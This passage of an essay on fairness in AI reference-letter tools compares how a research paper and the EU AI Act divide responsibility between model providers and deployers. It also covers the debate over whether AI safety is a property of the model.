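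The same questions apply to everyone involved in a reference letter. The developer trained the model, the letter company wrote the prompt, the employer bought the tool, and a manager signed the letter. A manager who sees that the draft omits Anna's team can fix that letter in a minute, but cannot see a pattern across 1,000 letters. The letter company can, if it tests for one. Only the developer can find out whether fifty other companies' tools have the same fault.

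*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* roughly divides duties between "providers", who make a general-purpose model available to others, and "deployers", who build it into an application. It says providers should fix flagrant faults, such as training data in which every picture of some group is offensive. They should also fund research into how their choices affect later uses, and disclose which deployers use their models and for what. Deployers are closer to the people affected, so the paper asks them to explain how they personalise responses and to test their systems thoroughly. It denies that this relieves providers of responsibility, because they keep much of the control and most of the resources.

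The duties it gives providers are still fairly light, on the grounds that nobody yet understands well how a fault in a model carries over into later uses. But some evidence suggests that written instructions leave more of a model's bias in place than fine-tuning does. If so, providers would know more about the likely effects of their models, and it would be reasonable to expect more of them.

The paper also sorts tests by whether they take place before or after release, use real or artificial data, and are run by the company or by outsiders. Reference letters show why one kind of test is not enough. After release, a company might rely on complaints, but a woman who never sees her letter won't complain about it. An outside auditor could look for the pattern but may not be able to get the letters. The company has the letters, but it benefits from choosing a generous limit. One sensible arrangement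 is for the company to run the test after somebody else sets the measure and the limit.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, divides responsibility in another way, by distinguishing a general-purpose model from an AI system. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Providers of general-purpose models must, among other duties, supply documentation to companies that build on them. Those who supply or use systems have separate duties, with stricter rules for uses the Act classes as high-risk. Legislators could therefore place duties on a model's maker without deciding whether the model itself can be unfair.

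The Act's labels differ slightly from the paper's. Under the Act, a company that puts an AI system on the market is a provider, and an organisation that uses one in its work is a deployer. The letter company would thus be a provider and the employer a deployer, whereas *Disclosure and Evaluation* would call the letter company a deployer. A contract or fairness report that uses these words should define them, or each company may assume that the other has done the testing.

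According to the same paper, early drafts of the Act required the data for high-risk systems to be complete and free of errors, but the final text requires this only as far as possible. The paper interprets the change as recognition that bias depends on context. Legislators may have made it simply because they noticed that no large dataset is free of errors. The final text also requires the data to be "sufficiently representative", which supports the paper's point better, because one has to know whom a system will affect before deciding whom the data should represent.

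### Where a problem lies and where to fix it

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor support their parallel claim about safety with the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email can be ordinary. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A model could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails at all.

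A model that drafts references is in a similar position. It processes one set of notes at a time, so it can't detect that it has left leadership out of 40 more women's letters than men's. However, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument applies less strongly to bias than to misuse. This may be because a criminal hides the purpose of an email and looks for a way round any safeguard, while a manager who wants a good reference for Anna isn't trying to get round anything. A developer could well improve the letters by training the model to stick to the notes, even though the model would still process only one set at a time.

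Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, calls safety a model property only in the sense that the model is sometimes the right place to intervene, which is an unusual sense of "property". Better brakes from the factory may likewise be the cheapest way to prevent a crash, even though the crash happens on a road.

Keeping the two questions apart lets the letter company and its supplier decide on practical grounds who should fix the fault. The company could change its system prompt in an afternoon and run the 1,000 letters again, but this would help only its own customers. The developer could retrain the model, which would cost far more but might help every company with a similar tool. Retraining might also change how the model writes stories or answers medical questions, so the developer would have to test those uses again. Changing the prompt is the obvious first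 step if the fault appears in one tool, but if it appears in fifty, it makes little sense for each company to find and fix it separately.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people like to treat safety as a property of models partly because it would make responsibility simple, since a company would be liable only if its model broke a safety guarantee. A certificate of fairness could have the same effect. The developer could point to the certificate, the letter company could say that it had bought a certified model, and Anna would still have a reference that didn't mention her team. Narayanan and Kapoor believe developers ought morally to bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since they profit from the good ones, but admit that the law has no way to make them.
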